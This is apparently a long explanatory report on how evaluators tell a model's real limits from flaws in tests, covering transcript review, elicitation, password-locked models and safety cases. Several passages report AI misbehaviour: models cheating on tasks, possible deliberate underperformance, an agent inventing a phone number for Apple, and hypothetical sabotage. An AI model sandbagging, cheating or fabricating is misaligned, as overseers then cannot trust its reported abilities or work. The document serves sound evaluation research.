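A failure that recurs on a rerun may still be limited to one model. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with mostly different steps in Checkers Jumping. Those errors therefore don't come from the puzzle itself or from something all language models share. A system that switched between models might avoid many of them.

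Other limits come from how developers train their models. Such a limit should appear in many models trained in the same way and disappear when someone trains a similar model differently. The loss of solutions during reinforcement learning fits this description, since Chen and colleagues largely avoided it by training only on problems the model had not yet solved. The tendencies to cut long answers short and to stop exploring too early may have a similar cause, but testing this would require training new models rather than trying new prompts.

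The broadest kind of limit would come from the architecture, the basic design of the network. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, so a limit of that design would affect them all, however developers trained them. Of the failures described here, counting is the most likely to come from the architecture. All of the more than 100 variants that Dai and Fan tested had a counting limit, and they found similar internal signals in Gemma 3 and in a Qwen model with a substantially different structure. But newer models can often count further, so training or size at least moves the limit, and testing existing models can't show how far it could move.

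Shojaee and colleagues applied their claim about "fundamental barriers" to current approaches in general, but their main evidence for the collapse came from five versions of reasoning models, all from about the same time and trained in broadly similar ways. That sample is too narrow to separate a limit of the architecture from a limit of early reasoning training. Even if no transformer could ever write out a million moves correctly in one answer, a system built from transformers could still produce them, as MAKER did by calling a model separately for every move.

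## How do evaluators tell a limit of the model from a limit of the test?

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an experiment in which nine models each made ten attempts at 71 hacking tasks. One model, which AISI calls B4, refused the task in about 30 percent of its attempts. It repeatedly wrote variations of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually through the tool for submitting answers. The scoring software counted these attempts as failures, but they don't show whether B4 could have solved the tasks.

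AISI only had to read the transcripts to explain these failures. Transcripts record everything a model writes and does during an attempt. When a transcript leaves the cause unclear, evaluators can rerun the task with one condition changed. If the model still fails, they can train it on similar tasks. Training takes the most work, but it can bring out abilities that no prompt has.

### Reading transcripts and sorting failures

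In 2024, METR proposed dividing failures into three kinds according to how easily an evaluator could fix them.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left | Fix the cause and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on practice tasks, but let failures in the final test stand |
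| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and let the remaining failures stand |

In the tradeoff example, telling the model to check less would help with this task but might cause careless mistakes on others. The practice tasks are separate from the final test because an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the model passes that test may build the solution into the set-up.

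METR's main test for a spurious failure is whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it. A spurious mistake should also recur in the same direction. A sentence in the prompt might correct a model that always underestimates how hard a task is, but a model that errs in both directions probably can't judge difficulty well.

METR described these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested. It also counts a failure as "real" if there is no obvious fix, even when better tools might help but would take a lot of work to build. The label therefore doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability.

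Evaluators classify some of the same failures differently. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark that used GPT-4o to classify failures, treats stopping early as a fault in the agent's approach, while METR treats giving up with plenty of budget left as spurious. The benchmark also counts timeouts as infrastructure problems "unrelated to agent capability", but an agent can run out of time because it spent hours on a hopeless plan. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a similar problem with tool calls, which may fail because the agent wrote the wrong instruction, because an outside service was down, or because the tool returned garbled data that the agent didn't check. An evaluator who records only "tool failure" can't tell whether the agent was at fault.

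METR originally wanted someone to read every final-test run that scored below the maximum. Evaluations now produce too much text for that, so language models do much of the reading. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend reading a sample by hand, writing a precise definition of the problem, having a model scan all the transcripts for it, and comparing the model's verdicts with people's.

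After a model scored lower than expected on a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, researchers checked the transcripts for refusals. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. A language model could check more flexibly, sorting transcripts into categories that ranged from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal. But it sometimes started doing the task in a transcript instead of grading the transcript, until the researchers made its instructions clearer.

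Transcripts can also show problems that scores alone would not, such as an evaluator's settings not working. AISI had set the reasoning models in its experiment to "high", but two of them hardly used their reasoning mode. Three others often gave up partway through and asked the user for help or said the task was impossible.

A model might also underperform deliberately, for example to appear less dangerous. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing this. The review also found many cases of cheating.

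### When the task itself is broken

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger problem in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer service test. The researchers started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and paid particular attention to those on which the better agents did worse. The researchers then used language models to judge from the transcripts whether each answer should have passed, and checked the flagged tasks by hand.

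Half of the 50 tasks turned out to be faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. (The score is the chance that a model succeeds five times in a row.)

Those two averages imply that the models scored less than 2 percent on the faulty tasks, so almost all of the improvement comes from removing failures that were nearly automatic. The higher average doesn't mean the models got better at the other 25 tasks. Anyone who used the original score to judge what the agents couldn't do would have been relying on bad evidence for half of the benchmark.

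Reviewing only failed runs biases the result upwards, because the evaluator will find runs wrongly marked as failures but not those wrongly marked as passes. METR acknowledges this in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The evaluation estimates the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. After reading failed runs, METR identified seven problematic tasks, and excluding them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28 percent, so the faulty tasks had lowered both models' estimates equally in proportion.

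Checking successes can have a much larger effect. eWEEK (2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. Evaluators who discount spurious failures should therefore check just as carefully for spurious successes.

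### What successful transcripts reveal

Transcripts of successful runs also contain information about ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether how a model solves easy tasks predicts how well it will do on hard ones. The researchers selected tasks that the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved. They used only the new models' successful attempts, so that pass rates couldn't help with the prediction.

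In the most accurate method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts, one from a new model and one from an older model whose ability was known. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate how the new model would perform on the harder tasks. Across 16 models and four fields, the average squared error on a statistical scale of ability was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed every new model was as good as the average older one.

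That baseline is easy to beat, since new models are usually better. But three other ways of using the transcripts, including scoring each one separately, did not clearly beat it. The comparisons were most reliable in coding and cybersecurity. The comparisons relied heavily on the model's reasoning, and hiding it made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. That could be a problem when comparing leading models, because companies often don't release the models' full reasoning. Even so, comparisons without the reasoning beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

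When the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, the method's judge greatly underestimated their ability in mathematics, with an average squared error of 6.20. It had learned to assess ability from older models, and the new ones worked differently.

This study's method could help evaluators decide which failures to investigate, although the study doesn't explain why a model failed any particular task. If a model fails a harder test but its solutions to easy problems look better than those of models that pass, its failure is worth investigating.

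### Changing one condition at a time

A transcript often shows what went wrong but not why. A model that abandons a promising proof may have been unable to find the next step, or may have stopped early to save tokens. An evaluator can check by rerunning the model with a larger token budget.

Suppose a model has failed five tasks once each. An evaluator then runs each task ten more times under the original conditions and ten times with each of three changes. The table gives the number of successes out of ten in this invented example.

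| Task | Same conditions | Larger budget | Code tool | Short hint | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | The model can do the task but is unreliable |
| B | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | The budget was too small |
| C | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | The model knows a method but can't carry it out without a tool |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | The model misses an idea or requirement that it can use once told |
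| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The model may lack the ability, or the task may be broken |

Without the plain retries in the first column, the evaluator might see five successes with a hint on task A and conclude that the hint had helped, when the model does about as well without it.

Koplow and colleagues' hidden-formula task is a real case like task C, and the car wash question is one like task D. A model can fail either kind of task for a long time even if it has most of the skills involved.

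When a model succeeds with added help, the evaluator still has to read the transcripts to find out what the help contributed. The model might have found the solution through web search, or a hint might have contained the hardest step. The evaluator can also try an irrelevant hint of the same length. If that works equally well, the model may have needed a different prompt rather than the information in the original hint.

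Ten runs per condition are enough to detect only large effects. Suppose an evaluator does ten runs with a change and ten without, and four of the 20 succeed. If the change made no difference, the chance that all four successes would be among the runs with the change is about 4 percent. Such a result would be fairly good evidence in a single planned comparison, but an evaluator who tries many changes on many tasks should expect some coincidences like this. A promising result should therefore be checked with new runs.

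Changing one condition at a time can miss obstacles that occur together. If a task needs both a code tool and a larger budget, the model will still fail when given only one of them, and the results will look like those for task E. The evaluator can avoid this by starting with every reasonable aid. If the model succeeds, removing the aids one at a time will show which ones it needed. If it fails with all of them, the evaluator has stronger evidence of a limit of the model.

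Before attributing a result like task E's to the model, the evaluator should check that the grader accepts a known correct solution and that somebody can solve the task with the information provided. Another model's success under the same conditions would also show that the task is possible.

METR used several of these checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any earlier METR evaluation, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried two other harnesses, and both seemed to do worse than its own. With OpenAI's Codex harness, the estimated time horizon was less than an hour, so an evaluator who used only that harness would have greatly underestimated the model. The comparison isn't exact because METR couldn't run all the harnesses on the same set of tasks.

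Running this procedure in full is expensive. One attempt at a FrontierMath Erdős problem can cost $300, so 40 attempts at a single problem could cost $12,000, even without raising the budget for each attempt. Evaluators can usually afford this only for failures that would change an important conclusion.

### Training the model on the task

Further training, or fine-tuning, may bring out an ability even when no prompt, tool or budget the evaluator tries makes a difference. The usual method is to show the model examples of good answers and adjust its internal settings so that it is more likely to write similar ones.

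If a model starts writing good programs after seeing one example, it was almost certainly able to program already. The example may have shown what kind of answer the evaluator wanted, but it couldn't have taught the model a programming language. If the model needs 100,000 examples, it may have learned the skill from them. No fixed number of examples separates recovering an ability from learning a new one.

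Evaluators can check whether training taught a skill or uncovered it by giving the same training to a similar model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill. A suitable model can be difficult to find, and the argument over whether RLVR adds to a model's abilities shows how hard it can be to separate the two effects.

To test how well training recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models that are known to have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

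Evaluators distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does well on typical examples of the task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do well, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it could not include a French dictionary.

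The main experiments tested models with about 7 billion parameters on writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. When the model had to write a long answer, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because the correct letter contains much less information than a complete program.

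With good examples, the model performed almost as well on three of the tasks as it did with the password. It performed much worse than with the password when it had to explain faults in code, probably because it couldn't imitate GPT-4's human-style explanations closely enough. Training also generalised well. Examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and training could recover abilities that the researchers had locked with different passwords.

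Poor examples worked much less well. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model usually ended up better than Llama but well below its hidden ability, and more examples didn't close the gap. This is a serious problem for testing advanced models, since people may not be able to write examples as good as the model could produce.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell whether an answer is correct. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faults. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that almost never solved the problems. Reinforcement learning can reward only the correct solutions a model produces. If a model had almost no successes to learn from, its failure after this training is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

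These locks may be easier to undo than natural obstacles, because the researchers added them to models that already had the abilities. To check, they trained some tiny models from scratch with the lock in place, on the task of applying a series of simple functions to four numbers. Recovering the hidden ability took two to four times as many examples as when they added the lock later. That was still a small number of examples, but the task was much simpler than the ones evaluators care about.

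In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* tested models with a lock that was harder to remove. The lock was made with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal activity a model needs for certain kinds of answer. The paper compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity while it runs.

| Method | Multiple-choice questions | Writing programs, with the stronger lock |
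|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the ability | Failed |
| Steering | Failed | Failed |
| Fine-tuning | Not the focus of the comparison | Recovered the ability |

Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions with both the ordinary password lock and the stronger one. An evaluator who saw only those results might have trusted prompting and wrongly concluded that the circuit-broken model couldn't write programs. Combining methods also seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access they need, but outside evaluators of closed models often lack it.

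### When does a failed search set an upper limit?

A successful attempt shows that a model can do at least that much, but to decide whether the model is safe, developers need a level of performance that it won't exceed in use. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines when training on a task could justify such a limit.

The argument depends on three claims. Whatever holds the model back in the final test must also hold it back on the training tasks. The training must reward the model for overcoming that obstacle. The reward must also change the model's behaviour enough for its test performance to come close to what it can do.

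Limited data can undermine the first claim. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test set, the developer has no chance to correct the problem through training.

The second claim can fail if the human training examples use methods that work better for people than for models. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training an agent to work like a person could therefore make it perform worse. Human graders may also fail to recognise a good answer if it is beyond their expertise.

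Even with good examples and grading, training may fail to bring out an ability because there are too few examples or because the model never tries the best approach during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research also describes a possible future model that keeps learning over a month-long task. If it developed that skill by generalizing from shorter tasks, developers might have no effective way to train the skill directly, and a failed attempt to bring it out would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

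Password-locked models can help test whether these claims hold, but only for abilities that researchers have already seen a model use, because they can't build a locked version of any other ability. These models also underperform because researchers trained them to, and underperformance with a natural cause might respond differently to training. Success with several kinds of lock would reduce this concern.

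An upper limit also goes out of date when someone invents a better prompt or harness. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict the model if necessary. After releasing the weights, it can no longer restrict the model, and no test team can try in advance everything that outside researchers might try later.

Outside evaluators also have to take some things on trust. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify these assurances. The assurances make a hidden ability less likely, but they can't cover techniques that OpenAI hadn't discovered.

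### Averages, rules and untested inputs

Even with unlimited access to a model, an evaluator couldn't certify every claim about it by testing. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that whether testing can certify a claim depends on whether the claim is about average performance or about every possible case.

A model's average success rate is relatively easy to estimate. If an evaluator draws tasks at random from the kind the model will face, about 740 are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. This holds for any model. Estimating the rate separately for each of $m$ unrelated subjects takes roughly $m$ times as many tasks.

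When the subjects overlap, a shared set of tasks can do much of the work. The evaluator gives each result more weight for subjects in which that kind of task is common. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tasks needed is at most on the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and $V$ measures how far the subjects differ from the best shared set. If the subjects overlap a lot, $V$ stays small and adding another subject takes little extra effort.

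Claims about every case are much harder to verify. Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that a model can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575, which makes about 1.1 trillion possible questions. The model might answer all of them correctly except for one block of 2,001. Even if the evaluator asked 100 million questions, the chance of hitting that block would be at most about 18 percent. If the questions missed it, the evaluator could not tell the model from one that never makes a mistake.

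Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple computing circuits with $n$ binary inputs. No evaluator who makes at most $T$ queries can reliably count a circuit's errors to within $M$ if

$$T(2M+1) \leq 2^{\,n-2}$$

The number of possible inputs doubles with every extra binary digit, so testing soon becomes infeasible. This is true even when the circuit is simple and the evaluator can choose each input after seeing the previous outputs. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for language models but haven't proved them.

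Testing can miss rare successes just as it can miss rare failures. Suppose a model can do a task only when the prompt contains a particular string of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a million different guesses would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of including the right one. Testing prompts therefore can't establish that no prompt would work. Such a prompt would hardly matter to ordinary users, who are very unlikely to type it by accident, but it could matter a great deal if someone had hidden the ability and knew the string.

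Evaluators can learn more from a test if they know something about how the model works. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity rules, which check whether an odd number of chosen switches are on. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that a system follows some parity rule, 20 random tests will miss a wrong one only about once in a million times.

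Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a leading language model, but looking inside a model, as Dai and Fan did in their counting experiment, can still provide evidence missing from its answers.

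## When is one attempt the right test?

One attempt is the right test when the user is stuck with the first result. This happens when an error is hard to undo, such as an AI agent cancelling a passenger's ticket by mistake, or when it goes unnoticed because nobody checks the answer. Retries, larger budgets and further training help an evaluator find the best a model can do, but these users need a model that usually gets the task right the first time. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, reports success on single runs by default, on the grounds that retries are impractical in that kind of work.

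Trying each task only once also has a statistical advantage. Suppose a model succeeds 90 percent of the time on half of all tasks of some kind and 10 percent of the time on the other half, so its true average is 50 percent. An evaluator can do 1,000 runs. With one run on each of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of the estimated average is about 1.6 percentage points. With ten runs on each of 100 tasks, it is about 4.1 points, because a sample of 100 tasks can easily contain too many easy or hard ones. An evaluator who has plenty of tasks and wants only the average is therefore better off running each task once, although one run provides very little information about any particular task.

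### Succeeding every time

A company that uses an agent for thousands of similar requests needs it to succeed repeatedly. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer service benchmark whose airline tasks later turned out to be half faulty, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, then

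$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If attempts are independent, an agent that handles a request correctly 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of handling it correctly ten times in a row ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that attempts often aren't independent in practice. If a faulty database causes the failures, for example, they tend to occur together.

An evaluator can estimate pass^k from $n$ runs with $c$ successes by calculating the share of all sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes, which is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With nine successes in ten runs and $k = 5$, the estimate is 50 percent, because half of all sets of five include the one failure.

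As with pass@k, the average score on a benchmark doesn't determine pass^k. A model with a 90 percent chance of solving each task has a pass^10 of 35 percent, while one that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the rest has a pass^10 of 90 percent. Users of the second model could learn which tasks to avoid.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran each task three times. Scores were two to three times lower when a task counted only if all three runs succeeded than when one success was enough. At that rate, a model that solves half the tasks at least once solves only 17 to 25 percent every time. It succeeds on some runs and fails on others for another 25 to 33 percent of tasks, so a single failure on one of these would be a poor guide to what the model can do.

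Papers also differ in which of these numbers they call capability. *SWE Atlas* uses the word for success in at least one of three runs, while *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it for the average success rate of a single run, so "the model's capability is 40 percent" could mean either.

### Tao's complaint about announced successes

A single-attempt test can miss some of what a model is able to do, but people who see only announcements of AI successes may not learn how often it fails. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao complained, "Successes are announced and failures are not." People who announce a success often don't reveal how many attempts they made or what they spent. Mathematicians may have guided the model, and some of the solution may already have been in the literature.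 Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the problems in these announcements.

FrontierMath Erdős answers these criticisms as follows:

| Criticism of announcements | What the benchmark does |
|---|---|
| They leave out failures | Fixes the 68 conjectures in advance and reports every result |
| They leave out attempts and costs | Allows one attempt per conjecture, with published limits on money and time |
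| People may have helped | Has the agent work alone in a published harness |
| The solution may already exist | Uses only conjectures with no known complete solution |
| Nobody compares the models | Gives five models the same conjectures |

Because the failures and costs are known, readers can work out that GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost roughly $10,000 each, which they could not have done from an announcement of the two solutions alone.

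However, an announcement can show something a benchmark misses. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, in three dimensions, and said that Claude Fable 5 had been used to discover it. The same model scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős. Anyone who saw only that score might have concluded that Fable 5 couldn't contribute to famous open problems, while the counterexample alone might have led people to expect it to solve some of the benchmark's 68 problems. The announcement is better evidence of what the model can achieve with a mathematician at an unknown cost, and the benchmark is better evidence of what it usually achieves alone for $300.

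Nothing in the table requires exactly one attempt. An evaluator who fixed ten attempts per problem in advance and reported all of them would answer Tao just as well, at about ten times the cost, because the evaluator would still have chosen the rules before seeing the results. Allowing only one attempt mainly saves money and, where experts have to do the grading, as in First Proof, spares them a lot of reading.

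Errors in a fixed protocol can also make the comparison less equal than it looks. The stand-in prices that nearly doubled Astra's real budget also made the tool that tracked its remaining money show the wrong amount. When Astra had actually spent $300, the tool showed about $140 left. Astra paced its work by that figure and might have worked differently with the correct one.

### One long attempt with help allowed

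In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose tests that give an agent one long task, or a few, usually in the real world. People may step in when something unrelated to the ability being tested gets in the way, and the evaluators study the agent's logs instead of relying on a score. The reasoning is that evaluators need many tasks to estimate average performance, but not to find out what an agent can do under good conditions.

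In a first trial, Claude Opus 4.6, running in a harness called OpenClaw, had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The project cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

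People stepped in five times. Four of those times had nothing to do with the agent's ability. Apple's rules required a person for some steps, such as certain login prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of where its login details were. If human help had been banned, the run would probably have counted as a failure because of a login prompt that Apple deliberately stops software from clicking.

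The success has limits too. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for a real one. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the trial didn't show whether the agent could handle a rejection.

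Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to reproduce and can't rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. They recommend reporting a success rate alongside the best case where possible. An open-world evaluation is still usually a single attempt, so if the agent had failed, the failure alone would have shown little. Researchers would have needed the logs to tell whether the cause was a forgotten password, a crash or something the agent couldn't do.

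### When safety depends on a model's inability

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of writing a working cyberattack on each attempt. A single-attempt test will miss this ability 99 percent of the time, but an attacker who can try 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed. If developers justify releasing a model by saying it can't do something dangerous, they need to test it with the strongest prompts, tools and training, and the largest budget, that an attacker could reasonably use.

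Developers rely on claims of inability. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In October, their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is not an independent test of what the models could do.

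If limited ability is the main reason to think a model is safe, underestimating that ability is dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

The right way to count successes depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry in private needs only one success. A model trying to sabotage its developer's work might be caught after its first slip, so it would have to get every step right. When testing for sabotage, an evaluator should still give the model the best available tools and budget, but the chance of succeeding every time is more informative than the chance of succeeding at least once. Failures are then stronger evidence of safety, provided the model was really trying.

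Failures that set a useful limit are also harder to find in recent models. METR's June 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged the model likely unable to "fully and reliably automate" leading research projects lasting several weeks. Its reasons included mistakes it had seen the model make, such as misreading subtle instructions, the trend across earlier models, and some information from Anthropic.

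METR relied even more on Anthropic in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. The evaluation drew mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with background information about trends. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, when it could read the model's reasoning. METR (2026) thought the next version, Mythos 5.2, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

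A judgement like this may well be correct, but it is very different from a measured limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

When a developer isn't certain that a model lacks a dangerous ability, one sensible response is to keep safeguards in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's pre-release tests, concludes that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty" and released the public version of the model with the same biological safeguards as the version before it.

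The card includes METR's summary, which shows how long METR had access and where its evidence came from. To interpret a failure on any one task, readers would also need to know how many attempts the model had and how many tokens it could use. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, gave the token limit.

Even a very long run of failures is evidence only about the current model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model could do after further training. This matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can train further.

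### What academic papers leave out

Most claims about what AI can't do come with far less detail than these safety reports. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first posted in May and revised in September, examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. A language model extracted the details, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

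| What the audit measured | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Abstract draws a conclusion about "AI" in general, not the model tested | 52.5% |
| Full text gives the date of the test | 18.4% |
| Full text says whether reasoning was on, for models that have it | 21.2% |
| Abstract says whether reasoning was on, for models that have it | 2.2% |
| Full text says whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
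| Full text gives every relevant setting the audit looked for | 1.2% |

(The full-text figures come from the quarter of papers whose full text the researchers could obtain.)

Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented example of how this misleads people. A study tests GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, with a bare prompt, and its abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. The study may be accurate about GPT-4o mini with reasoning off and no tools, but the newspaper report leaves out those conditions.

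Papers also tend to test models that are out of date. The audit compares models on an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. At the estimated time of testing, the best model in the typical paper was 10.45 points behind the best one available, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In about 5 percent of the papers from 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older.

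The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a test date. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduces the typical gap to 3.83 points. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the typical gap was 3.52 points. The work in these papers may have been more careful than most, but the true gap could still be much smaller than the headline figure. The gap stayed above zero under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

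The audit covers both favourable and unfavourable findings. Papers with negative conclusions tested models that were no further behind the best ones than those in papers with positive conclusions, so the audit doesn't support the suspicion that sceptics pick weak models. Because the researchers didn't rerun any of the studies, the audit can't show how many of the negative findings would change with a newer model or better settings.

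They use SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, to illustrate what might be at stake. In their example, nine changes, such as switching to an older model and removing tools, cut a score from 80.8 to 9.9 percent. This is weak evidence about elicitation because six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three that are direct measurements each also involve a change of model.

### Fair comparisons with people

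Claims that AI can't do something often imply that people can. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a result is hard to interpret when it lacks a human comparison that readers would expect. That comparison is also a test result, and it depends on how much time the people had, what tools they could use and whether they could revise their work.

Comparing AI systems with mathematicians on First Proof can mislead, because the benchmark favours the mathematicians. They have solved all ten problems in every batch because the organisers chose only problems that the contributors had already solved. Nobody recorded the problems they had tried and abandoned, and Tao complains about the same omission in AI announcements. The contributors could also put a proof aside and return to it weeks later, while each AI system had 24 hours in the later batches. FrontierMath Erdős has the opposite bias. Its human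 success rate is zero because Bloom chose only unsolved problems, so Astra's 3 percent doesn't show that it is better at mathematics than people.

"Humans can solve it" may also mean only that somebody did. If ten people each have a 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of them will is 97 percent. Comparing that with a model's single attempt gives the humans ten tries and the model one. It would be fairer to compare the average person with the model's average attempt, or the best of ten people with the best of ten attempts.

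People and AI systems don't have to be tested under identical conditions. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system for diagnosis should compare it with doctors who can look things up and consult colleagues, and let the system use the tools it would have there. A psychologist studying how people and models reason might take reference books away from both.

### What a report of failure should include

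Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, with three items at its core: the exact version of the model, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that these would take about two sentences. Kapoor and colleagues also ask evaluators to state what ability they are testing, and to report costs, publish logs and record every human intervention. To judge whether a failure shows that a model lacks an ability, readers need somewhat more:

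| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date and reasoning setting | The result may not apply to other versions or settings |
| Prompt, tools and harness | The model may have lacked something the task requires, such as memory |
| Limits on tokens, money and time, and how many runs reached them | A run that was cut off may have been close to succeeding |
| Attempts per task, and how the score combines them | One failure rules out very little, while 100 rule out a success rate above 3 percent |
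| Feedback and human help | A failure after detailed hints is stronger evidence than one without them |
| Refusals, crashes and blank answers, counted separately | These are not failed attempts to solve the task |
| Evidence that the task is solvable and the grader accepts a correct answer | Otherwise every model may fail |
| Time, tools and revisions allowed for any human comparison group | People may have had an easier test |
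| Other ways of drawing out the ability that the evaluators tried | A claim that the model can't do the task depends on how hard they looked |

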